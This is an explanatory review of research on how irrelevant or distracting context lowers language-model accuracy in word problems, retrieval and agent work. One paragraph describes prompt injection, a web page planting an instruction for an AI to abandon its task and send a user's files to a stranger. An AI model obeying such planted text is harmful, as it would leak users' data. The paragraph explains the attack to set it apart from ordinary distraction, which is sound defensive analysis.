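# How irrelevant context lowers the accuracy of language models, and when AI agents gain from filtering it

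## What a language model reads and what counts as irrelevant

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. Its context is all the text it takes in before producing the next piece, including the user's question, instructions from whoever built the application, documents, the output of other programs, and whatever the model has already written. Some of this text is usually irrelevant to the question, and models often answer worse when it is included. This problem has become more important in practice as models have begun to work as agents, which collect their own context over many steps.

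In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family a school arithmetic problem. Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, each bar lasts her two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The model correctly answered $48. The researchers then added a sentence about a neighbour of Maria's who buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. They had checked by hand that their added sentences left the solution unchanged, but the model now answered $96. It had multiplied $8 by twelve, as if a bar lasted one month, and had not used the number ten. Under a different prompt, which had it break the problem into smaller questions first, it did use the ten and answered $960. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) found that an irrelevant passage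 still lowered accuracy on graduate economics problems by 12.3 percentage points, averaged over 38 models.

### From text to answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Models split text differently, so the same four-digit number takes three tokens in Meta's Llama models and five in Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Liu (2026) in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached one million tokens in early 2024 and Meta's Llama 4 reached ten million a year later, according to *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from Chroma, which makes a database for document search. A window of that size holds several long novels, but its size doesn't show how well the model uses the text in it.

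The operation that connects one token to another is attention. To compute the next token, the model gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches the current position, and then turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax. For the part of the context that holds the answer (the evidence), Liu gives the weight, in slightly different notation, as

$$w_E = \frac{e^{s_E}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

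Here $s_E$ is the score of the evidence, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the scores, including $s_E$. A model repeats this calculation across many layers, and within each layer in parallel units called attention heads, each with its own scores.

Suppose the evidence scores 10 and each of a thousand other tokens scores 0. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000 and $e^0$ is 1, the evidence gets about 96% of the weight. If one more token also scores 10 because it looks just like the evidence, the evidence's share falls to 49%, and deleting all thousand fillers would raise it only to 50%. Because the weights always sum to one and none is exactly zero, irrelevant text always gets some share of the weight, and the size of that share depends on its scores.

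The text a model writes also becomes part of its context. In chain-of-thought prompting, which produced both the $48 and the $96, the prompt contains an example solved step by step, and the model then writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A reasoning model writes such steps without an example because its training rewarded long chains of them. The steps help with hard problems, but every later token depends on them. In the soap problem, the model copied the sentence about the neighbour into its working before it made the mistake.

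Much of the remaining context comes from outside. In retrieval, a search program looks through a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the context. Agents also add to the context as they work. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The context starts with instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a task. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a test, and ordinary software carries it out and appends the result to the context. The model then reads the whole context again, including the new result, and writes its next request. After fifty rounds, most of the context may consist of file contents, error messages and abandoned attempts, and nobody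 has checked whether any of it is still relevant.

### A definition and its edges

A text is irrelevant to a question if an ideal reader, one who makes no mistakes in reasoning, would give the same answer with it as without it:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, \text{text}) = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

Here "question" includes any evidence given with it, such as the price of Maria's soap. The reader must also not already know the answer. Someone who knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany learns nothing from a sentence that says so, and the equation would count even the best evidence as irrelevant.

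Experimenters mostly use a simpler check, which is whether the answer key stays the same. Akimitsu's two versions of each problem share one verified answer and one worked solution. This check works well for arithmetic problems, but on other tasks it accepts too much text as irrelevant. Adding the false sentence "The capital of Germany is Munich" leaves Berlin in the answer key, but it would influence a reader who did not know the answer, so it does not satisfy the equation.

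Relevance also depends on what else is in the context. If the question is what colour Ana's locker is, "Ana has locker 31" does not help by itself and "Locker 31 is green" hardly helps, but together they give the answer. A program that judges passages one at a time can therefore discard a passage needed for the answer. A second copy of the evidence adds nothing once the first is there.

*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts context into five classes, taken from earlier work on retrieval and conflicting knowledge. Its running example is a short text followed by the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is".

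| Class | Example | Relation to the question | Irrelevant by the equation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | States the answer | No |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | States a rival answer | No |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | Same kind of fact about something else | Yes, except that it rules out Paris |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | A sensible statement from an unrelated domain | Yes |
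| Random | "Calculator." | A stray word or string that states nothing | Yes |

The equation's definition of irrelevant text is therefore broader than the "irrelevant" label in Kukreja and colleagues' scheme, because it also covers related and random text. The broader definition suits agents better, because much of the useless material in an agent's context is on topic. The three classes may still affect a model differently. For example, the sentence about Paris tells an ideal reader almost nothing about Germany, but it can help a model by serving as a solved example of the task.

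In the broad sense, a distractor is a piece of irrelevant context that an experimenter adds or that a model might use instead of the evidence. Chroma uses the word only for text on the same topic as the evidence and calls the rest "irrelevant content". Retrieval researchers usually use the term "hard negative" for a distractor that closely resembles the evidence in topic, wording or format.

Contradiction is one of three other sources of error that are easy to confuse with irrelevance. A reader who finds both Berlin and Munich in the context has to decide which source to trust, and even an ideal reader may have no way to tell. Unlike the $96 for soap, an error there can be a reasonable response to bad information.

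Planted instructions are harder to classify. A web page may contain an instruction for any AI system that opens it to drop its task and send the user's files to a stranger. The instruction has no bearing on the user's question, so it is irrelevant by the equation. But it does harm because the model follows it as a command, and its author can keep rewording it until some version works. Security researchers treat this as an attack called prompt injection. A stray paragraph about shampoo has no author trying to get past a defence, so a measure that handles stray text may do nothing against planted instructions, and vice versa.

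Any added text makes the context longer, so a fall in accuracy may come from the content of that text or only from its length. To separate these effects, Liu keeps the total length and the position of the evidence fixed and changes only the surrounding text. The evidence is a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." The surrounding text is either neutral material (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or lookalikes, which are statements in the same form about the codes of other things. Some lookalikes happen to give the river a different code, and Liu counts these contradictions separately. Few experiments separate neutral material, lookalikes and contradictions in this way, and the distinction matters a good deal for judging the effect of length alone.

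### Two hard cases

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that produces wrong invoices. In its fourth step, it looks up the name of the tax module in a settings file, which also has a line that sets the date format to day before month. That line is irrelevant to finding the module. But three steps later the agent writes code that reads dates from the invoices, and without the line it may well swap days and months.

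The equation needs a question, but an agent faces a series of them. We can replace the question with the task, so that a text counts as irrelevant only if it would leave an ideal reader's choices unchanged at this step and every later one. This definition seems right, but it is impossible to apply with certainty at step four, because the later questions do not exist yet. Anthropic warns engineers that when a model condenses a long history, cutting too much can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later". If the agent can reopen the settings file, dropping the line at step four does little harm, provided that something left in the context shows that the file is worth reopening.

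The other hard case is a detail that seems to be there for a reason. A baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, and six of the afternoon rolls are misshapen. How many rolls does she have to sell? Addition gives 70, but many people would answer 64 because they would assume the misshapen rolls were mentioned for a reason. They would be relying on a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice put as "Be relevant". *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) presents this rule alongside a related principle from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, that whatever a speaker openly communicates is presumed to be worth the listener's effort.

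Listeners assume a reply is relevant even when it seems off topic. In a test item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), someone asks Betsy how Alex performed at a talent show, and Betsy replies that Danny's performance was excellent. The reply doesn't mention Alex, but the listener infers that Alex did not perform especially well.

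For a reader who knows these conventions, Betsy's remark changes the probabilities and so is relevant. What a reader can infer from a text's presence depends largely on how it got into the context. A person who poses a problem chooses its details, so a reader can draw conclusions from the choice. A directory listing includes a file simply because the file exists, so a reader can't conclude anything more from seeing it there. Search results fall in between, because a search program picks passages for their similarity to the question, which is only a rough sign that they are useful.

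An added sentence makes a fair test only if a reader who expects every remark to have a point would still reach the same answer. The sentence about the shampoo of Maria's neighbour easily meets that standard. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them were a bit smaller than average. The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the training data contained similar problems in which such a remark did call for a subtraction. An answer of 185 kiwis is harder to defend than one of 64 rolls, even though school problems rarely mention a number without a use for it, because small kiwis still count toward the total.

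### The name "context rot"

The popular name for these problems, "context rot", came from the programmers' forum Hacker News. On 18 June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a comment by the forum user Workaccount2 on his blog and credited it with coining the term (Willison, 2025). Workaccount2 described models that get stuck on a programming problem and "poison their own context". The user wrote that output gets worse as the context grows, especially with "lots of distractions and dead ends", and that with Gemini 2.5 the decline began to show at around 100,000 tokens even when the context was good.

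Chroma made the term "context rot" widely known with its report of 14 July, whose subtitle ties it to the number of input tokens. Credit for coining the term also soon shifted to Chroma. In *P6*, a write-up of a talk by the Chroma researcher Kelly Hong, Hamel (2025) attributes the term to Hong, and Liu credits Chroma's report with the name. Anthropic then defined context rot by token count alone, as a decline in accurate recall as the number of tokens rises.

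So the same two words can refer to length, to distracting material, or to a model's own failed attempts piling up in its context, and these problems call for different remedies. If length is the problem, cutting any text should help, but if the problem is text that only looks relevant, cutting neutral text will help little. Workaccount2's workaround was to have the model summarize the session and then start a new one from the summary. That shortens the context and removes both distractions and failed attempts, so if the model does better afterwards, we can't tell which of the three was the cause.

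## One irrelevant sentence in a short problem

One added sentence hardly changes the length of a problem, so if accuracy falls, the content of the sentence is almost certainly the cause. Shi and colleagues used this idea to build GSM-IC (grade-school math with irrelevant context), the benchmark that Maria's soap problem comes from.

### A hundred easy problems

The base problems come from GSM8K, a widely used collection of more than 8,000 school word problems. Shi and colleagues picked 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty need only two steps, and none needs more than seven. In one problem, Jeanne has five tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that take 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she has to buy eight more. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day" just before the question.

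The researchers varied three features of the added sentence. It could be on the problem's topic or about something else, such as a shoe size. It could mention a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, or a stranger called Ada. Its number could be within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range. The combinations gave 58,052 variants, and they tested 4,000 of them. They also reworded questions that the added sentence made ambiguous. For example, if it mentions Kim's mother, "she" in "How many cherry saplings does she have left?" has to become "Kim".

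Shi and colleagues scored the results in two ways:

$$\text{micro}=\frac{\text{variants solved}}{\text{all variants}}\qquad \text{macro}=\frac{\text{base problems with every variant solved}}{\text{all base problems}}$$

Suppose a model is tested on two base problems with four variants each, and it solves all four variants of one and three of the other. Its micro accuracy is 7/8, or 87.5%, but its macro accuracy is 1/2, or 50%, because a base problem counts as solved only if the model solves every variant. The table gives the main results for code-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

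| Prompting method | Original problems | Micro accuracy with an added sentence | Macro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example solved step by step | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6.0% |
| One example split into smaller questions first | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18.0% |
| One example solved as a computer program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5.0% |
| No example, only "Let's think step by step" | 44.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Smaller questions first, majority vote of 20 attempts | 99.0% | 93.4% | 45.0% |

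With a single attempt per problem, the best method solved 18 of the 100 base problems no matter which sentence was added, which is 19.1% of the 94 it had initially solved.

Macro accuracy becomes stricter as the number of variants grows. The 4,000 tested variants come to about 40 per base problem. If the model had solved each variant independently with a probability of 77.5%, it would have solved all 40 for about four base problems in 100,000. It did so for 18% of them, which means that its errors were clustered. The model could solve some problems with almost any sentence added, but often failed on others.

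The model could still solve the fragile problems. When it made 20 attempts at each variant, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the variants. The added sentence only made each attempt less likely to succeed, which is why a majority vote recovered so much of the lost accuracy.

The topic of the irrelevant sentence mattered most. When the prompt included one example solved step by step, micro accuracy was 63.1% for sentences on the topic of the problem and 80.7% for off-topic ones. Names shared with the problem lowered it from 76.6% to 68.3%. The size of the number made little difference, with accuracy at 70.2% for numbers of similar size and 74.6% for other numbers. When the model first split the problem into smaller questions, on-topic sentences still lowered accuracy by 12.6 points, but shared names and similar-sized numbers each lowered it by about one point or less.

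The model often used the number from the irrelevant sentence in its calculation. In one problem, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. When the problem also included her mother's monthly rent of $10, the model answered $66 under three prompting methods.

Irrelevant information can also make people worse at solving problems. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies from 1979, 1999 and 2002 that found this effect in some adults and children. They also cite Jia and Liang, who showed in 2017 that distracting sentences written to mislead could sharply lower the accuracy of the question-answering programs of that time. The 2023 experiment showed that much more capable models still had this weakness, even when the added sentence was harmless and came from a template.

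### What the kiwi problem shows

The problem about Oliver's kiwis, in which o1-mini subtracted five small kiwis from the total, comes from a harder test called GSM-NoOp. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers, and then added a clause that looks relevant but requires no operation. These clauses usually describe the objects that the model has to count or price, whereas most of the irrelevant sentences in GSM-IC are about another person.

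| Model | Without the clause | With the clause | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably don't reason formally. On their account, a model matches a problem to the most similar ones in its training data and reproduces their solution steps. Training problems rarely contain unnecessary facts, so the model turns every statement into an operation. For example, it tends to treat a "discount" as a multiplication whatever the context.

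GSM-Symbolic's best evidence for a deep problem is that worked examples did not fix it. Models saw eight solutions to the same question with different numbers and without the irrelevant clause, so they only had to repeat the procedure. Performance barely changed for the models the paper highlights, although some that were weaker on ordinary problems improved a lot. Eight examples in which the solution ignored such a clause did not help Llama 3 8B or Phi-3 either. In GSM-IC, by contrast, a single example containing an irrelevant sentence raised micro accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%.

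The Apple paper also relied on a test without irrelevant text, in which changing only the names and numbers in a problem lowered the accuracy of nearly every model. This suggests that the models had memorized solutions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran this comparison on 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. These results weaken the general case for pattern matching, but Długosz and colleagues did not examine the NoOp questions, which lowered accuracy far more.

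Soon after the Apple paper, the blog post *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024) gave a different explanation. It used Grice's rule of relevance to argue that a listener may suppose the questioner mentioned the small kiwis because they shouldn't be counted.

How well this works depends on the question. In another NoOp problem, we buy ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and have to work out how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The official answer is $60. Both o1 models removed the donated items first and answered $39, which is a fair reading of a strangely worded question. o1-preview's answer to a problem about school supplies is much harder to defend. The task is to find what Liam should pay now, given this year's prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The supplies cost $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered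 $261.90, which was last year's price. A belief that every detail matters might explain why the model tried to use the inflation rate, but the answer is still wrong.

The conversational explanation cannot cover some cases in GSM-IC. No convention of conversation makes Ada's shoe size relevant to the price of a fairground ride, yet off-topic sentences such as those about shoe sizes still lowered code-davinci-002's accuracy from 95.0% to 80.7%.

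Qu and Gomes (2026) ran a more controlled test in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Apple never released its NoOp questions, so they rebuilt the set with clauses that Claude Opus 4.7 proposed and a person selected. For each NoOp clause, they also wrote two neutral clauses of matching length, one that used the same number purely as description and one with no digits. Working step by step, Llama 3.3 70B solved 95.0% of the plain problems, 94.1% of those with the digit-free clause, 89.8% of those with the descriptive number, and 78.0% of those with the NoOp clause.

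So an extra clause lowered accuracy by about one point, including a number in it by another four, and wording it so that it seemed to require a calculation by a further twelve. A program that simply used every number in the problem should have done equally badly on both clauses with numbers. The same model solved 91.2% of the problems when the extra clause did require another calculation, which is more than it solved when the clause only seemed to require one.

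Qu and Gomes then looked inside the model and traced the NoOp errors to the stage where it chooses which operations to perform, before it fills in the numbers. They argue that the model solves problems in an orderly sequence with one fragile stage. This is evidence against the claim that the model does nothing like reasoning. It does not explain why the model chooses the wrong operation, since a reader who took the irrelevant clause as a hint would also choose different operations.

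*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 retest of frontier models posted on the forum LessWrong, tested the conversational explanation more directly by removing questionable clauses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new NoOp clauses, and two AI auditors judged whether each was truly irrelevant. On the questions whose clauses passed, no model's loss of accuracy was statistically distinguishable from zero, whichever auditor's judgments were used.

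This is good evidence that flawed questions can inflate the effect, but it is not conclusive. One auditor kept 12% of the questions and the other kept 36%. Their agreement was weak, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A modest loss of accuracy is also easy to miss in small samples. And an auditor that rejects clauses for seeming relevant will probably reject the most tempting distractors along with the ambiguous ones, so the remaining questions may just be easier.

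The conversational explanation therefore accounts for some of the NoOp errors, but probably not for most of those that weaker models make. The experiments show that models often fail to judge whether a detail matters to the question, especially if it resembles details that usually matter. People also make this mistake, so it isn't enough to show that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

### More distractors and longer solutions

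GSM-IC and GSM-NoOp both add one sentence or clause to a problem. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a benchmark called GSM-DC to vary the number of distractors and the length of the solution separately. Each problem starts as a graph in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. One path through the graph is the solution. The researchers attach extra quantities that the solution doesn't need, and a program turns the whole graph into sentences and shuffles them.

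One problem asks for the number of meat markets on an arts campus. The campus has three T&T supermarkets, a science park has one more Zion Market than that, and there are four times as many meat markets as Zion Markets. These facts are enough to solve the problem, but it also gives the number of supermarkets on an engineering campus and defines the number of seafood supermarkets as a sum of three other quantities. A model can easily start calculating the number of seafood supermarkets, because the problem includes all the information needed to do so.

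Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%.

These low figures measure step accuracy, which counts a solution as correct only if every equation in it is correct and uses only quantities the model has already defined. A solution with one bad line counts as wrong even if its final answer is right. Final-answer accuracy also fell as distractors increased, but it stayed relatively high. The benchmark is therefore better at detecting when distractors disrupt a model's reasoning than at predicting how often a user would get a wrong answer.

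A simple calculation shows why longer solutions should suffer more. If a model gets each step right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets all $d$ steps right with probability

$$A = q^d$$

For Grok-3-Beta at five steps, an accuracy of 43% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.84, and 19% to about 0.72. With these values of $q$, accuracy on a two-step problem would fall from 71% to 51%. The same drop in $q$ would therefore eliminate 28% of the correct two-step solutions and 56% of the correct five-step ones.

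Real steps are not independent, which probably lowers accuracy further. Once a model calculates an unneeded quantity, that quantity stays in its context and can enter later equations. Each step also gives the model another chance to choose the wrong thing to calculate next.

Yang and colleagues describe the depth effect with a power law, in which the error rate grows in proportion to $m^\delta$ for $m$ distractors. They report that $\delta$ for Grok-3-Beta rises from about 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five. The higher value does not fit their own accuracies. An error rate that goes from 57% to 81% as distractors increase fifteenfold gives

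$$\delta = \frac{\ln(81/57)}{\ln 15} \approx 0.13$$

An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the initial 57% by almost four, which is impossible. The plotted results do show a steeper decline on deeper problems, but the fitted exponents don't reliably measure how much steeper it is.

Extra steps were also less of a problem in GSM-IC when the model first listed the smaller questions it had to answer. With that method, it solved 81.5% of the variants that needed more than two steps and 74.9% of those that needed two. With an ordinary step-by-step example, it did slightly worse on the longer problems than on the two-step ones. Listing the questions may help because it specifies what information is needed before the model comes across a distracting fact.

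Some of the drop in accuracy on GSM-DC may come from the added sentences separating the useful ones. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) gave five open models a target word problem among several others. The models solved 89.5% of the targets when each problem's sentences stayed together and in order, but 55.1% when the same sentences were shuffled across problems. Both versions contained the same sentences, so the drop came entirely from having to find the relevant ones and put them back together.

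GSM-DC also tested whether training helps, using Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. After training on clean problems of up to fifteen steps, the model reached a step accuracy of 82.0% on clean problems of that length but only 35.9% on ones with distractors. Training on problems with many distractors instead raised accuracy on distracted problems to 78.0% without lowering it on clean ones. This supports Apple's suspicion that models are vulnerable partly because their training problems contain so few unnecessary facts. But on distracted problems with 16 to 22 steps, longer than any in training, training with distractors raised accuracy only from 13.2% to 18.6%.

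### Where models stand in 2026

The scores from 2023 and 2024 no longer apply to the best models. In the audited retest of frontier models, adding a truly irrelevant clause to a school problem had no measurable effect on accuracy. Results for smaller open models vary more and depend a good deal on the kind of text added.

Models do well when the irrelevant text has nothing in common with the problem. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models a four-step chain of rules ("If X0 then X1") mixed with up to 128 rules about unrelated symbols. Accuracy declined only gradually as the number of irrelevant rules grew, and large numbers of them hurt some models but not others. However, the correct answer in this part of the test was always "True", so a model could score perfectly without following the chain. This is a real concern because the instruction-tuned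 models scored essentially zero when a contradiction among the rules made "Indeterminate" the correct answer.

Word problems give a better comparison with GSM-IC. The five models that Gupta and colleagues tested remained fairly accurate on arithmetic when the number of surrounding problems increased moderately. They did worse when the surrounding problems shared the target's topic but required a different operation. Shi and colleagues found something similar three years earlier with much weaker models, whose accuracy fell most when the irrelevant sentence was on the same topic as the problem.

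*DAGGER* (2026) reports the largest recent losses, on Bengali word problems with added distractors. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model, fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Reasoning models did much better overall but still lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points, and they wrote about five times as many tokens as standard models. The use of Bengali may have made the task harder for all the models. The most harmful distractors gave a quantity belonging to someone other than the person the question was about, and error rates on these ranged from 46% to 94% across the groups of models.

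## Irrelevant text that resembles the evidence

In school word problems, the irrelevant additions that lowered accuracy most were on the problem's topic or gave a quantity that belonged to the wrong person. A model that answers from retrieved documents often receives similar text, because the search program selects documents that resemble the question. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse. A passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse matches the question closely but does not answer it.

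That passage is a hard negative. The term comes from training search programs, where a negative is a document that doesn't answer the question. A hard negative is easy to mistake for a document that does, which makes it useful for training. *MUDDLE* (2026) is one of several benchmarks that now use hard negatives to test language models, by surrounding the one relevant document with lookalikes.

### Why search programs return lookalikes

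Many search programs turn the question and every passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and score each passage by multiplying the two lists together:

$$s(q,d) = \vec{q}\cdot\vec{d}$$

A retrieval program gives a passage a high score when it is about similar things to the question, without checking whether it contains the answer. For example, Wikipedia may have dozens of passages about Napoleon's household but only one that gives the colour of his horse. Any other passages the program returns will be on a similar topic but won't answer the question.

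Retrieving fewer passages reduces the number of lookalikes but risks missing the evidence. In Cuconasu and colleagues' tests, an older search method that scores passages by the words they share with the question ranked a passage containing the answer first for 30% of the questions, and ranked at least one in the top ten for 67%.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how tempting the irrelevant results are. They gave a model a question with one irrelevant passage and told it to answer from the passage or reply "NO-RESPONSE". The distracting effect of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the probability that the model answers anyway:

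$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting on average than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second program that reads the top twenty passages more closely and reorders them, made the irrelevant passages in the first few places even more distracting on average. The better the search program, the more closely an irrelevant passage must resemble the evidence to rank highly. Better search should therefore return fewer irrelevant passages, but the ones that remain will be more distracting.

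### Related passages and random ones

Cuconasu and colleagues gave four small models 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, each with the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. They then added either related passages that lacked the answer or passages picked at random from all of Wikipedia. The table shows the accuracy of Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 when the passage with the answer came just before the question.

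| Passages added | Related to the question | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% |

Adding one related passage lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. Accuracy was slightly lower still, at 40.7%, when that passage came from a search program trained on hard negatives. Llama 2 also did worse with a few random passages, but with fourteen it did a little better than with the evidence alone. Another model, MPT, improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages. But the benefit depended on the order. When the evidence came first, followed by eighteen random passages and then the question, Llama 2 answered only 34.7% correctly.

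The paper became known for its surprising advice to retrieve a few passages and fill the rest of the context with random ones. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original results and then looked at what the models had written. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, or "NO-RES" if no passage contained one, and the software cut off every reply at fifteen tokens. With this set-up, the newer Llama 3 scored 14.6% with the evidence alone and 68.7% with twelve random passages added. But with the evidence alone, nearly three quarters of its replies were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". The random passages seem to have helped mainly by making Llama 3 less likely to write a placeholder.

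Mazuryk and colleagues then gave the models a clearer instruction, in the chat format used in their training, and allowed replies of 100 tokens. Llama 3 now scored 87.0% with the evidence alone and 85.1% with fourteen random passages added to it. The other four models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points. With a second version of the instruction, Qwen 2.5 still gained about two points from random text, so a small benefit may exist in some set-ups, but it is too small and unreliable to justify adding random text on purpose.

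The replication is weaker evidence about related passages, because Mazuryk and colleagues retested those only with the old prompt and two old models. They found the same large losses, but the faulty prompt may have distorted these results too. Amiraz and colleagues provide a better estimate from seven open models. They scored irrelevant passages by how much each one distracted a given model, then placed one beside the evidence. A passage that scored below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while one that scored above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, lost 5.9 points with a high-scoring passage. Amiraz and colleagues had selected the high-scoring passages because the same model had tended to answer from them, so a typical search result probably does less harm.

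One test question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The evidence names *Honeysuckle Rose*. When the added passage reported a mistaken belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the small model Falcon 3 3B answered with that film. It answered correctly when the added passage was about other Willie Nelson songs in films.

This difference seems to be general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote four kinds of distracting passage for the experiment. Those that offered a wrong answer with a disclaimer were the most distracting on average, and those that only covered a related topic were the least. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models judge passages before using them. The models easily identified passages that belonged to other questions, but had more trouble with ones that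 asserted a plausible wrong answer. Passages on a related topic are therefore more distracting when they also contain something that could pass for the answer.

Several passages that resemble the evidence can lower accuracy more than one does. *NanoKnow* (2026) repeated part of the 2024 design with the small open model nanochat. Accuracy fell from 44.7% with one related passage between the evidence and the question to 37.8% with four.

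### NoisyBench and its headline figure

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested hard negatives on a much wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven existing datasets. Three test answering questions from documents, three test reasoning, and two test tool use in customer service for a shop and an airline. The other three, grouped under alignment, test for social bias and for troubling attitudes such as a drive for self-preservation.

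Each of the 2,766 questions appears in four conditions: on its own, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with a hard negative. The document datasets already had hard negatives. For the other tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, with instructions to make the problem harder without changing the correct answer. The researchers discarded 2.7% of the data after automatic checks for texts that gave away or altered the answer.

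The paper tested seven reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with random documents, 19.6% with random chat history and 38.3% with hard negatives. These falls are relative, so the last is a drop from 77.8 to 48.0. The paper's abstract reports a larger fall of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models.

That figure comes from a single small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and it depends heavily on the type of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which for eleven scores is

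$$H = \frac{11}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_{11}}}$$

A harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so a score close to zero can outweigh all the others. With hard negatives, the 8B model scored 0.8 on the shop's customer service tasks and between 8.1 and 61.0 on everything else. The reciprocal of 0.8 makes up 72% of the sum and pulls the harmonic mean down to 6.3. If that score had been 2.8, the harmonic mean would have been 12.9, about twice as high. The ordinary mean of the same eleven scores is 26.8, which is 45% lower than the 48.5 without distractors.

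The table shows the drop in the ordinary mean for each of the seven models, calculated from the paper's scores. The last column gives the published figure for hard negatives.

| Model | Random documents | Random chat history | Hard negatives | Hard negatives, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 16% | 29% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 17% | 26% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 15% | 13% | 25% | 34.2% |
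| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | 19% | 21% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14% | 15% | 36% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 22% | 18% | 36% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25% | 23% | 45% | 80.6% |

Hard negatives are still the most harmful condition for every model in the ordinary means, so the paper's main finding holds. But some differences nearly disappear. In the published averages, the 8B model's score falls by 64.2% with random documents and 29.2% with random chat history, but the two falls are almost the same in the ordinary means.

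The losses behind these averages also vary widely by task and model. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of document questions, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost 35 points on the same mathematics problems.

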